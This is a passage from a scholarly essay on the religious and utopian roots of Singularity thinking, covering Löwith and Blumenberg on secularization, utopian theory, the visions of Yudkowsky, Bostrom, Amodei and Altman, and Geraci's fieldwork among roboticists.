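Religious sources are easier to find in earlier writing, but their connection with the Singularity is harder to show. Francis Bacon, the English statesman who promoted experimental science, cited his own. The title page of his *Great Instauration* (1620) shows a ship sailing out between two pillars, above a line from the Book of Daniel about many people passing to and fro and knowledge increasing. In Daniel the line concerns the time of the end, and Bacon read it as a prophecy of his own age of voyages and discoveries. The preface explains the pillars by likening people's mistakes about their own powers to "pillars of fate set in the path of knowledge".

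Bacon's *New Atlantis*, which his executor published in 1627, the year after Bacon's death, describes an island with a great research institute called Salomon's House. The executor's preface also calls it the College of the Six Days' Works, after the six days of Creation. The institute's purpose includes "the effecting of all things possible". A list of desirable inventions published with the story includes longer life, some restoration of youth and the making of new species. Elsewhere Bacon wrote that humanity lost both its innocence and its power over nature in the Fall, and that religion could repair the first loss and science the second.

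Bacon had an enormous influence on how people organise research, and through that on every engineer. Kurzweil inherited his confidence in organised invention in this way, but could do so without also inheriting the hope of recovering what Adam lost. The wish for a longer life is much older than Bacon.

The Marquis de Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while in hiding during the French Revolution. It was published posthumously in 1795. He divided history into ten epochs, the tenth being the future, and expected the human lifespan to lengthen with no limit that anyone could set. Kurzweil also uses numbered epochs that extend into the future. Transhumanists such as Bostrom and James Hughes count Condorcet among their forerunners, but this is mostly evidence of whom they admire. Krüger finds that Condorcet's book significantly influenced the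 English utilitarians, which is more useful evidence because it concerns his readers. Condorcet was hostile to the Church, so tracing the expectation back to him would not by itself show that it came from religion.

Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian, made the proposals closest to those of Moravec and Kurzweil. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who thought that God had left the resurrection to us. He wanted everyone alive to join in a "common task" of using science to bring back every ancestor who had ever lived and settling other planets to make room for them. Historians later gave the name Russian cosmism to Fedorov and a loose group of thinkers with similar interests, including the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. As a young man, Tsiolkovsky read in the library where Fedorov worked and was grateful for his help, though it is uncertain how much he learned there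 about space.

The connection with the American writers is much weaker. The first book-length selection of Fedorov in English appeared in 1990, two years after *Mind Children* proposed bringing back the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil has talked of recreating his own father, whose death affected him deeply, but grief explains that wish without any influence from Fedorov. Even a Russian immortality project need not have been inspired by him. In 2011 the internet businessman Dmitry Itskov began a project to move human personalities into computers by 2045. Krüger finds that Kurzweil strongly influenced the project and that its stages were called "avatars" after Hindu mythology.

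In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble placed many such figures in a single history and argued that Western technology had never separated from religion. According to Noble, some monks in the early Middle Ages began to treat the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost, and the same hope later motivated Bacon and the Americans who built nuclear weapons, spacecraft and artificial intelligence.

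Noble has good evidence that many of these people were devout. But for most of the thousand years he covers, nearly everyone in Western Europe was Christian, including the people who disliked new machines or took no interest in them. To show that faith drove invention, he would need to show that the devout invented more than other people, or invented different things. His evidence is weakest for artificial intelligence, because Minsky and Moravec regarded religion as an obstacle. There his argument depends mostly on their talk of immortal minds, which again shows only that their ideas resemble religious ones.

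### Löwith and Blumenberg

A larger claim is that people can inherit a religious way of thinking about history without reading religious books. Evidence about who read whom cannot settle this claim. Its best-known defender is Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who left Germany under the Nazis and wrote on the subject in America.

Löwith started with the Greeks, who in his account expected the future to be much like the past. The historian Polybius thought that constitutions rise and decay in a cycle, so one could predict what form a state would take next, though not exactly when. He admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would one day fall too. The Hebrew prophets, by contrast, looked forward to a future that would give everything before it a purpose, and Christians adopted this view.

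In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, Löwith places the shift from religious to secular explanations of history between two books. Bishop Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681) still explained events by God's providence. Voltaire's *Essay on the Manners and Mind of Nations* (1756) explained them by human will and reason, but kept the idea that history as a whole is heading for fulfilment. Löwith argued that this idea could not have come from looking at events, because events show no overall meaning. The publisher's summary of his 1949 book, *Meaning in History*, calls modern interpretations of history "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result".

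Blumenberg's book, first published in German in 1966, opens with an attack on this kind of argument. The word "secularization" once referred to the seizure of Church property, and he used that meaning to set a standard of proof. Anyone who says that progress is secularized salvation, he argued, should be able to identify what was taken and show that it first belonged to Christianity and that someone else took it. He thought Löwith had failed to do this, for several reasons.

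In Christian eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing. The two expectations also differ in mood. By the time the idea of progress appeared, people associated the end of the world more with terror than with hope, so it is hard to see how one expectation could have turned into the other.

Blumenberg also proposed another origin for the idea of progress. Astronomers had found that their measurements became more accurate as the time between observations grew beyond a single lifetime, so they had a working example of knowledge that accumulates. Meanwhile, writers and artists were arguing that modern work need not be inferior to that of the ancients. The idea that progress is endless began as a disappointment, since Descartes had seriously expected to complete physics and medicine in his own lifetime.

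Yet Blumenberg did think that modern ideas of progress owed something to Christianity. Christianity had claimed to know the meaning of all history, from the Creation to the Last Judgment. When people stopped accepting that answer, they kept asking the question, and modern philosophers felt obliged to reply. So they stretched the modest observation that science improves into a theory of where the whole human race must be going. Blumenberg called this process, in which a new idea takes over a position that an old doctrine has left vacant, "reoccupation". Christianity had once done the same with the questions of Greek philosophy.

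Löwith replied to Blumenberg in a 1968 review. Torbidoni (2020), in *Secularization, a valid category?*, sides with Löwith and quotes his central point, that to secularize something means to move it from another world into this one. The difference in content that Blumenberg had found is therefore what we should expect if Löwith is right. Torbidoni adds that Löwith never needed an unchanging Christian "substance" to pass from one age to the next, and that the two accounts are closer than Blumenberg believed.

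This answers the first objection to Löwith but leaves his thesis hard to test. If secularization only means hoping on earth for what people once hoped for in heaven, almost any large hope in a formerly Christian country might qualify. Someone still has to show that the earlier hope produced the later one. The two philosophers agree that Christianity taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for, which seems to me the most secure part of either account.

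Eric Voegelin, an Austrian political philosopher who also emigrated to America, made a harsher charge in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). Christianity, he argued, puts the fulfilment of history beyond history and leaves believers in uncertainty. Some people cannot bear the uncertainty, so they claim to know where history is going and try to bring about its end within this world. Voegelin called this immanentizing the eschaton (the last thing). He traced it to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit and expected the last to begin soon.

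Voegelin found Joachim's pattern in progressives, Marxists and Nazis, and he called them all Gnostics, after ancient sects that sought to escape the material world through secret knowledge. A category broad enough to cover all three movements is of little use for understanding any one of them. The label is also odd for revolutionaries, who want to rebuild the world. It suits Moravec better than Marx, because Moravec wanted to leave the body behind.

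### Kurzweil as a test case

Löwith would have recognised the pattern of Kurzweil's history, which treats everything since the first atoms as preparation for what comes next. According to Torbidoni, Löwith accepted that science and technology advance. He objected to the belief that history will improve human nature itself, and considered talk about the "man of the future" a trivial symptom of that belief. Kurzweil's plan to replace our "version 1.0" bodies is a very clear example of it.

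Kurzweil's prediction fits Blumenberg's conditions less well. Endless life is not clearly a Christian idea in origin. Blumenberg notes that immortality is missing from the biblical texts written before the Babylonian exile, and that early Christians described heavenly bliss largely in terms borrowed from Greek philosophers. Kurzweil's Singularity also comes from faster computers rather than from outside history, which makes it progress in Blumenberg's sense. But Kurzweil gives a date for a threshold after which life will be utterly different, which brings him closer to eschatology than Condorcet was.

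Voegelin's charge fits the last of Kurzweil's epochs, in which history reaches its fulfilment inside the physical universe. But the charge also implies that Kurzweil is fleeing the uncertainty of faith, and we cannot tell from the charts and dates in his books whether he is.

Reoccupation describes Kurzweil best. He forecasts that engineers will be able to recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Trends in computer chips don't require him to say what the universe is for, but he does, claiming that it will wake up. His forecast for the 2020s would be no better or worse without that claim. Blumenberg would probably not have defended the cosmic part. VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization* points out that his defence of the modern age does not extend to the religion of progress or its worldly eschatologies.

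Kurzweil's Unitarian upbringing is also some evidence of a religious origin. Krüger connects the promise of immortality for everyone with an 1803 declaration that God will finally restore "the whole family of mankind" to holiness and happiness. He warns against making too much of this, because other Singularity writers reached the same conclusion without that upbringing. He is right, and the link is even weaker than he suggests, because the declaration came from the Universalists, a separate church that merged with the Unitarians only in 1961, when Kurzweil was thirteen.

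### Progress, the frontier and cybernetics

Kurzweil had more recent sources than the Book of Revelation. His law of accelerating returns has a clear precedent in the eighteenth century, when many writers thought that progress was speeding up. The historian Edward Gibbon described progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Krüger observes that this belief appealed to people then for the same reasons it does now. They could expect the benefits within their own lifetimes, and those who worked for progress could expect to share in them.

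This source was not entirely secular, however. Krüger cites the scholar of religion Ernst Benz, who found the same sense of acceleration in Christian expectations of the end. Columbus was convinced that the end was approaching, and saw the lands he reached as Satan's last empire, which Christians had to convert. Löwith and Blumenberg argued about how progress took the place of salvation, but they mostly had French and German thinkers in mind. In Britain and America, most writers on progress never gave up their belief in providence. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister, believed that people carried out God's plan when they improved science and government.

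The American frontier is a less convincing source. In Krüger's account, the Puritans of Massachusetts saw it as the border between a moral world and a wilderness, and in the 1840s Americans began to speak of a "manifest destiny" to spread across the continent. Once they had settled the West, they applied the image to science. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's scientific adviser, called his 1945 report on research policy *Science, the Endless Frontier*, and *Star Trek* later called space "the final frontier". Krüger concludes that Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil based the Singularity on this metaphor.

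He shows that the image was everywhere in American culture, but not that any of the three took the idea from it. Vinge said he drew his own comparison from the physics of black holes. The two images also differ, since settlers cross a frontier and farm the other side, while Vinge's horizon hides what lies beyond it. Several of the people who shaped the idea came from other countries, Good from England, von Neumann from Hungary and Ulam from Poland. The frontier may help explain why Americans took to the Singularity so readily, but that is a separate question from where its authors got the idea.

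Evidence of direct teaching links the expectation to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Krüger points out that Minsky, who defined human beings as a type of information-processing machine, taught Kurzweil and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler at MIT. Uploading depends on this definition. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had written in 1950 that people are patterns that perpetuate themselves, and had considered whether a person could be sent by telegraph. A reader could get from these ideas to Moravec's robot surgeon without believing in a soul.

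Good came to the subject through wartime code-breaking and computing. His most obvious borrowing from a prophetic text is a joke. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, he suggested that Russian and American ultraintelligent machines might merge into a world government under the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" The slogan adapts Marx, whom Löwith counted among the heirs of Isaiah. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the joke, even if the joke could be used to trace his machines back to the Hebrew prophets.

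### The comparison with Japan

Another way to look for a religious cause is to compare what people expect of robots in cultures with different religious backgrounds. Geraci compares the West with Japan, where he found little apocalyptic religion around robots. He draws a strong conclusion from the Western side of the comparison, that belief in uploading and transcendent machines results from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture.

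In Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, a sacred power called kami can be present in trees, rocks, people and things people make, so a robot can have a spirit just as a river can. The engineer Minoru Asada told an interviewer that Japanese people think everything has a mind, even a glass or a wall. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it.

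The contrast is far from showing that Christianity produced the American expectation. Japan and the United States also differ in their industries, popular fiction and recent history, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of religion from the effects of these other differences.

Geraci also compares popular books about the future of the mind with a different kind of evidence, mostly ceremonies and remarks about physical machines. Some of the Japanese customs have little to do with robots in particular, since he mentions similar annual rites for printing blocks. The roboticist Mori, whose remark about the Buddha-nature journalists like to quote, has denied that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

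The idea also spreads easily between countries. Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has spoken enthusiastically about the Singularity for years, though he studied in California and may have encountered the idea there. The recent believers in India suggest that people can pick up the expectation from books and websites without a Christian upbringing. Two engineers in the same San Francisco office, one raised in a Buddhist family and the other in a Baptist family, would make a better comparison than Tokyo and Pittsburgh.

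## Reading the promised world as a utopia

Most people who hope for the Singularity describe a world they would like to live in. Scholars of utopia study such descriptions by asking what the author finds missing in the present and how the author expects to reach the world described. Their approach can show what people want from the Singularity, which we can't learn from knowing which religious writers, if any, influenced Moravec or Kurzweil.

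### Desire, real possibility and the break

The British sociologist Ruth Levitas defines utopia as the desire for a better way of being. Levitas (2008) notes in *Being in Utopia* that in everyday speech, a utopia is a perfect but impossible society. Her definition requires neither perfection nor impossibility, so a critic can call the Singularity utopian without showing that it won't happen.

Many people fear that forcing a utopia on imperfect human beings could end in repression. Levitas (2007), in *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, argues that this danger comes mainly from treating utopia as a goal. She prefers to treat it as a method, which means describing a better society in enough detail for other people to object, and then revising the description. In *Utopia as Method*, she includes asking what kind of people would live in the new society and what institutions they would have.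 Singularity writers say a great deal about the people, whom they expect to be healthier, cleverer and happier, but much less about the institutions.

The German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch asked which hopes people should take seriously in *The Principle of Hope*, most of which he wrote in American exile between 1938 and 1947. He called a wish an abstract utopia if it only consoles people, and a concrete utopia if present conditions already tend towards it. He thought of the world as unfinished, and considered something really possible when some of the conditions for it exist and people could still bring about the rest. In 1700 the wish to fly was a daydream. By the 1890s, when Otto Lilienthal was gliding from hills near Berlin, powered flight was closer to a plan, although Lilienthal had no suitable engine.

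The test depends on the judgment of the person applying it. Bloch believed the Soviet Union was building a concrete utopia, and in the 1930s he defended Stalin's show trials.

The American critic Fredric Jameson cared less about what a utopia contains than about its attempt to picture a radical break with the present, even though he thought the attempt was bound to fail. Reviewing Jameson's 2005 book *Archaeologies of the Future* in the London Review of Books, Terry Eagleton writes that utopias with a cure for all our ills interested Jameson least. Jameson thought that most people can't imagine any alternative to their own society, and that a utopia at least forces them to think about a break with it. In *The Politics of Utopia*, he doesn't claim that reviving utopia will automatically lead to a new politics, "only that we will never come to one without it".

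Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, thought Bloch's kind of hope was dangerous. The German title of his 1979 reply, which translates as *The Principle of Responsibility*, alludes to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*. Jonas argued that someone who expects a perfected humanity can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it, because that goal outweighs everything else. Modern technology increases the danger because its effects are vast and often permanent. He therefore wanted people to give more weight to credible bad forecasts than to credible good ones. He thought a statesman may gamble with a nation's future to save it from destruction, but not to improve a tolerable life, and that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

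### Seven descriptions of a better world

Yudkowsky wrote the most fervent description at the age of twenty. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) calls Singularitarians "the partisans of the Singularity", people who work to bring it about. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013), Mark Plus coined the word, and Yudkowsky later gave it this narrower, activist meaning.

David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, published *The Hedonistic Imperative* online in 1995. He proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes in the voice of a future being who wants the reader to bring it into existence. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems.

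The most recent descriptions come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described what could go right in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), describes what could go wrong on the way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a much shorter and calmer piece, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025, which says that people will still "swim in lakes".

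| Text | What ends | Who decides | Who shares in it | Break or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce, 1995 | Suffering | Largely scientists and parents | All sentient animals | Steps, over generations |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Every evil, including death and stupidity | Whoever builds the first superintelligence, then the machine | Everyone, even if the result is extinction | Break, perhaps in milliseconds |
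| Bostrom, 2008 | Ageing, mental limits, misery | No answer | The living, the unborn and artificial persons | Steps, with no timetable |
| Bostrom, 2024 | Any practical need for human effort | Assumes good government | Mostly human beings | Starts after the change |
| Amodei, 2024 | Most disease, much poverty | A coalition of democracies, then voters | Everyone in time, poor countries later | Steps, within 5 to 10 years |
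| Amodei, 2026 | Eventually, the need for human labour | AI companies and democratic governments | Everyone, if governments share the wealth | A few turbulent years |
| Altman, 2025 | Scarcity of intelligence and energy | Companies build, society sets limits | Everyone, through cheap access | Steps, already under way |

### What each writer wants to remove

Jameson suggested reading a utopia by asking which root of all evil its author has removed. For More it was private property, and for Yudkowsky it is a shortage of intelligence. Yudkowsky lists the evils he is working to stop, from child abuse and cruelty to torture and tyranny, and adds, "All of it. Permanently." He notes that 150,000 people die every day and says he can look any of the world's victims in the eye because he is trying to help. So his work gives him part of what he wants, relief from feeling helpless, before any Singularity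 happens.

Pearce thought misery was rooted in our genes. People who become richer or freer tend to drift back to about their old level of happiness, so he expected social reform to do little about it. He proposed "gradients" of well-being, in which a bad day would still be better than the best days people have now. He wanted to keep these differences because if everyone felt the same unbroken bliss, nobody would have a reason to do one thing rather than another. He also wanted to redesign wild animals and their ecosystems to end the animals' suffering, and he gave animals a more central place than any of the other writers did.

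In Bostrom's letter, the narrator sets the reader three tasks: make life secure against ageing and death, expand the mind, and raise well-being. Levitas argues that one advantage of utopias is that they let us imagine what it might feel like to live in another society. The letter attempts this, but its narrator repeatedly admits failing, and says that a reader's best moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the actual sun. Jameson would have expected this failure. The letter leaves the reader with a strong sense that life could be far better, but very little idea of what people in Utopia do each day.

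Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. He thinks biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He estimates that major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology.

Amodei gives several reasons why more intelligence would speed these discoveries up. The same few people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some arrive late. Researchers knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many don't depend on one another, so a large number of clever researchers could pursue them at once. He concludes that AI could speed them up tenfold, but he is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into a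 single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

By Bloch's standard, Amodei's promises vary considerably. He expects vaccines and treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, and vaccines that designers can quickly adapt to a new virus already exist. His suggestion that people might live to 150 has less support. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but concedes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, often of children. Preventing early deaths doesn't show that anyone can slow ageing. He has better evidence in drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, though rats live only a few years.

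Altman wants to remove scarcity but would leave much of present-day society unchanged. In a 2003 essay, Jameson repeated the remark that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. The future Altman describes fits this remark rather well. He expects immense wonders by 2035, perhaps including space colonies, but also that people with ideas for start-ups will finally "have their day in the sun". Amodei goes further and thinks that in the long run "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", though he admits that nobody has worked out what should replace it.

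### What the break does

Yudkowsky's *Principles* relies on the break itself to bring about nearly all of the utopia. He describes the Singularity as "something really cool that happens when we press a button". Since this one event could end every evil, he needs no separate plan for disease or tyranny.

The same reasoning leads him to the gamble that Jonas feared and that Jonas's rule forbids outright. He accepted that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might use people's atoms for something else. Even if everyone knew this in advance, he wrote, humanity might still share the goal, because dying to create something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

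Yudkowsky had another argument that Jonas would have found harder to dismiss. He expected someone to eventually build either a superintelligence or a nanotechnology superweapon, and he thought the weapon would lead to a very short global war. If every course puts humanity at risk, Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity doesn't help us choose one. The argument therefore depends on whether the danger from nanotechnology is real. A quarter of a century later, nobody has built such a weapon, and Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, which is fairly close to what Jonas would have advised.

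Readers could take either caution or urgency from Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia". Its narrator promises that they will never have to throw themselves "over a precipice", compares the change to a baby growing into an adult, and warns that many a moth has died in pursuit of a brighter future. But the narrator also defines guilt in Utopia as "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner", which is a reason to hurry.

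Altman tries to describe a Singularity without a radical break. He opens by saying that "we are past the event horizon", then says that the Singularity "happens bit by bit" and that progress is one smooth exponential curve. He is right that such a curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so no particular year stands out as the moment of change. But he also imagines robots that build more robots, and AI that does a decade's research in a month. If these feedback loops raised the growth rate itself, progress would no longer follow his curve, and there would be a radical break after all.

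Altman's reassuring tone has also been criticized. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman does say that the industry must first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, but he doesn't say what to do if superintelligence arrives before the solution. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was thinking, for the first time in over a decade, about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence.

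Amodei takes "the Singularity" to mean a break that would transform the world in seconds or days, and he rejects that idea. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and asks what else a task needs, as an air force needs pilots as well as planes. Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories but lack the data to choose between them, so more intelligence would not help them much. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and laws and habits slow down even inventions that work. AI could loosen some of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. The break in his account is only one of speed, with a familiar kind of progress arriving in a tenth of the usual time.

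### Amodei on prophets

Amodei also objects to the way other people talk about the Singularity. In 2024 he complained that some heads of AI companies speak like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He called it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms", and said that science fiction trappings such as uploaded minds and space exploration make readers take the subject less seriously. In 2026 he extended the complaint to pessimists, criticising "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. In a footnote he adds that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

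In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, liked much of the 2026 essay but objected to the label, which makes it easy to dismiss people who say plainly how bad they think the danger is. Someone who concludes from an argument that AI will probably kill everyone need not be religious about it, and Amodei has to answer the argument either way. He does so at some length, replying that the usual case for disaster assumes machines with a single, narrow goal, whereas the models his company studies behave in more varied and stranger ways.

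He himself calls the future he hopes for "a thing of transcendent beauty", expects many people to weep when they see it, and describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that will test "our spirit and our soul". This is less inconsistent than it looks, because he objects mainly to certainty and self-importance, and he says repeatedly that he could easily be wrong. But he still promises nearly as much as a prophet would. He thinks that most people now alive might eventually live as long as they want. His version is better mainly because he names diseases and a number of years, so readers can check his predictions.

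### Who gets there, and who chooses

Critics can object that these writers use the break to avoid politics. They describe life after it in detail but say little about who will control the transition or who might be left behind. Two of them acknowledge the importance of politics in parentheses. Bostrom's narrator declines to advise on "matters theological or political (decisive though these may be)", and Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" we could in theory have anything else. The description of *Deep Utopia* starts from the hypothetical that humanity has already governed superintelligence well.

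Yudkowsky at least has an argument for leaving politics out. He wrote that the forces involved would be so great that differences between human beings would matter no more than a pond matters to a tidal wave, so the Singularity would treat everyone alike. He also defined "Singularitarian" to exclude anyone who wants godhood only for themselves. The comparison is weak because a machine, unlike a tidal wave, has builders, and how it treats people depends partly on what they tried to make it do and whether they succeeded. Yudkowsky half admits this when he says that a Singularitarian who expects the first group to control the universe must be willing to let another Singularitarian get there first. The rest of humanity would share the result without having a vote on it. He also opposed banning or regulating dangerous technologies, which removes the usual way for people who aren't engineers to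 have a say.

Others have made the same complaint about *Deep Utopia*. In the blog review *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith borrows from Orwell to predict that some people in utopia will be more equal than others. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom imagines only human beings there, although most minds in a world with such powers would be of new kinds. Bostrom can reply that he set these matters aside to study one question properly, as philosophers often do. That seems reasonable for a book about the meaning of life, though a plan would need to address them.

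Amodei gives the most direct reply, since he includes a political programme. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will on its own favour democracy or peace. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and deny its rivals the chips they need. The coalition would use its military superiority to put pressure on other governments and offer them a share in the benefits, until even hostile ones found it better to accept. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991".

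So he can't fairly be accused of ignoring politics, though one can dislike his politics. Most of the world's people live outside any likely coalition of this kind, and they would be choosing whether to accept terms that others had written. His hopes for them are also modest compared with the rest of the essay. He thinks perhaps half of the new health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In his "dream scenario" their economies grow by 20 per cent a year. Starting from the $2,000 per person he gives for sub-Saharan Africa, that makes about $12,400 after ten years, or less if the population grows, compared with the $75,000 he gives for the United States today.

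By 2026 Amodei was more worried about inequality inside rich countries. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people. If AI does their work, they lose that leverage, and a few people with fortunes in the trillions could end up controlling policy. Rockefeller's wealth at its height was about 2 per cent of American GDP, and Amodei estimates that Elon Musk has already passed that share. His remedies include progressive taxation, more philanthropy and better data on lost jobs. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings.

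Yet Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because companies and authoritarian states would carry on. Altman similarly tells society that the takeoff has begun, then asks it to start discussing the "broad bounds" on AI. On both accounts, citizens can influence how the benefits are shared but not whether to take the risk. This is realistic if the competition really is unstoppable, but the people who say so lead two of the competitors, so the claim needs better evidence than their word.

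Another possible reply, along the lines of Levitas and Jameson, is that a utopian writer who had to explain every law and election on the way would never finish, and might never imagine anything new. Jameson (2023), in *Fredric Jameson on Why Socialists Need Utopias*, still wanted utopias to persuade people that change is possible. This reply is a good defence of Bostrom's letter, which is clearly not a business plan. It works less well for Altman, whose company is building what he describes. Amodei comes closer to Levitas's method when he invites economists and other experts to write a better version of his essay, though he has already chosen the goals they should work towards.

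### A world with nothing left to do

Even if all of this goes well and everyone is included, people might have nothing worth doing. Bostrom calls this "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that older utopias rarely had to deal with this problem because people in most of them still fall ill and run short of things, and only handle both better.

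Jonas had raised a version of the problem against Bloch, who expected that people freed from drudgery would turn their hobbies into their main occupation. Jonas answered that a hobby is enjoyable partly because it is a break from something more serious. If it has to fill a whole life, it becomes a kind of duty, even though nothing depends on whether it gets done.

In *Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between two forms of human redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by building a culture of leisure, in which schools teach children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Deep redundancy is worse because machines also make the leisure pointless. People don't need to exercise if tiny robots can condition their bodies during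 sleep, or to study if a machine can write knowledge straight into their brains.

Amodei's answer deals mainly with the shallow form. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, even though better cyclists exist. But in Bostrom's world he could become faster overnight without cycling. He would have to care about having done it himself, by a method he knew to be unnecessary. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is just such a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and that people in utopia would spend their time on games. The idea isn't far-fetched, since golfers already choose to use clubs when they could carry the ball to the hole by hand. Jonas doubted that games could support a whole life.

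Altman writes that a farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of us have "fake jobs", yet we find them important. He adds that people care about one another and not very much about machines. There would then still be many things that no machine can do for us. A father who keeps his daughter's drawing on the fridge, for example, doesn't want a better drawing by someone else. But Amodei lists romances with AI systems, and even addiction to them, among the dangers of the coming years. If people come to prefer the company of machines, they will need one another less, and this source of purpose will shrink.

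Bostrom gives two main answers of his own. The first is that life in a solved world could be so rich in pleasure and beauty that it would make up for a lack of meaning. Machines could also set people challenges to work at, which he calls "artificial purpose". The second is that a meaningful life may not require being useful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could not do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in a solved world would have more opportunity to do than we have.

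Hammerton finds this attractive but incomplete. Bostrom can't say that pleasure makes up for lost meaning without a way to weigh one against the other, and he doesn't supply one. He also shows only that one plausible theory of meaning allows for a good life in utopia, without defending that theory against its rivals. A sick person who needs a cure may find the discussion premature, and Bostrom himself jokes that we are in "no imminent danger of running out of woe". The problem also arises only if the change is total. In the first decade that Amodei describes, people would still have to run clinical trials, persuade others to take vaccines and argue about who pays for them.

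## Fieldwork and surveys: who holds the expectation and what they do with it

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom describe what they hope for, but their books don't show how many readers were convinced or what those readers did about it. To find out, anthropologists have done fieldwork with people who expect technology to save them from death, and psychologists and pollsters have surveyed thousands of others about superintelligence and the end of the world.

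### A robotics laboratory and a hobby website

When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Moravec had worked there for years, so it was a good place to look for signs that the hope of uploading shaped everyday research. Many of the older staff had known him and read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction.

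In Geraci's interpretation, the apocalyptic imagination permeates many robotics communities but is rarely conspicuous. It seems simpler to say that these roboticists had heard of uploading and had little interest in it. He accepts that robotics research doesn't depend on such promises. An engineer designing a firefighting robot has to make it climb stairs whatever she thinks about immortality. Writing for CenSAMM in 2018, Geraci recalls an email from Moravec, who had left for a company that designed warehouse robots. Moravec said that building the future left him no time to discuss it.

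Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, with robots.net and other outlets promoting the survey. Thirty per cent of respondents had read at least one of the books he calls Apocalyptic AI, most often one by Moravec or Kurzweil. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about robotics enthusiasts in general. Kurzweil's fans are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about the future of robots than people who visit a robotics site for technical help.

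If readers of these books were twice as likely as other visitors to answer, a true share of about 18 per cent would show up as 30 per cent. To correct for this, Geraci would have to know who saw the notice and ignored it. More answers wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias. The survey also counted readers, who aren't necessarily believers. Geraci himself, for example, has read these books and remains unconvinced.

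Geraci suspects that faith in the Singularity is more common among AI researchers than among roboticists, but his evidence is thin. Part of it is a quip by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, that Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Geraci also cites a special report on the Singularity in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000. Most of its contributors thought the Singularity was a long way off or impossible. The report shows that the editors found the idea worth debating, not that they believed it.

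### People who plan not to die

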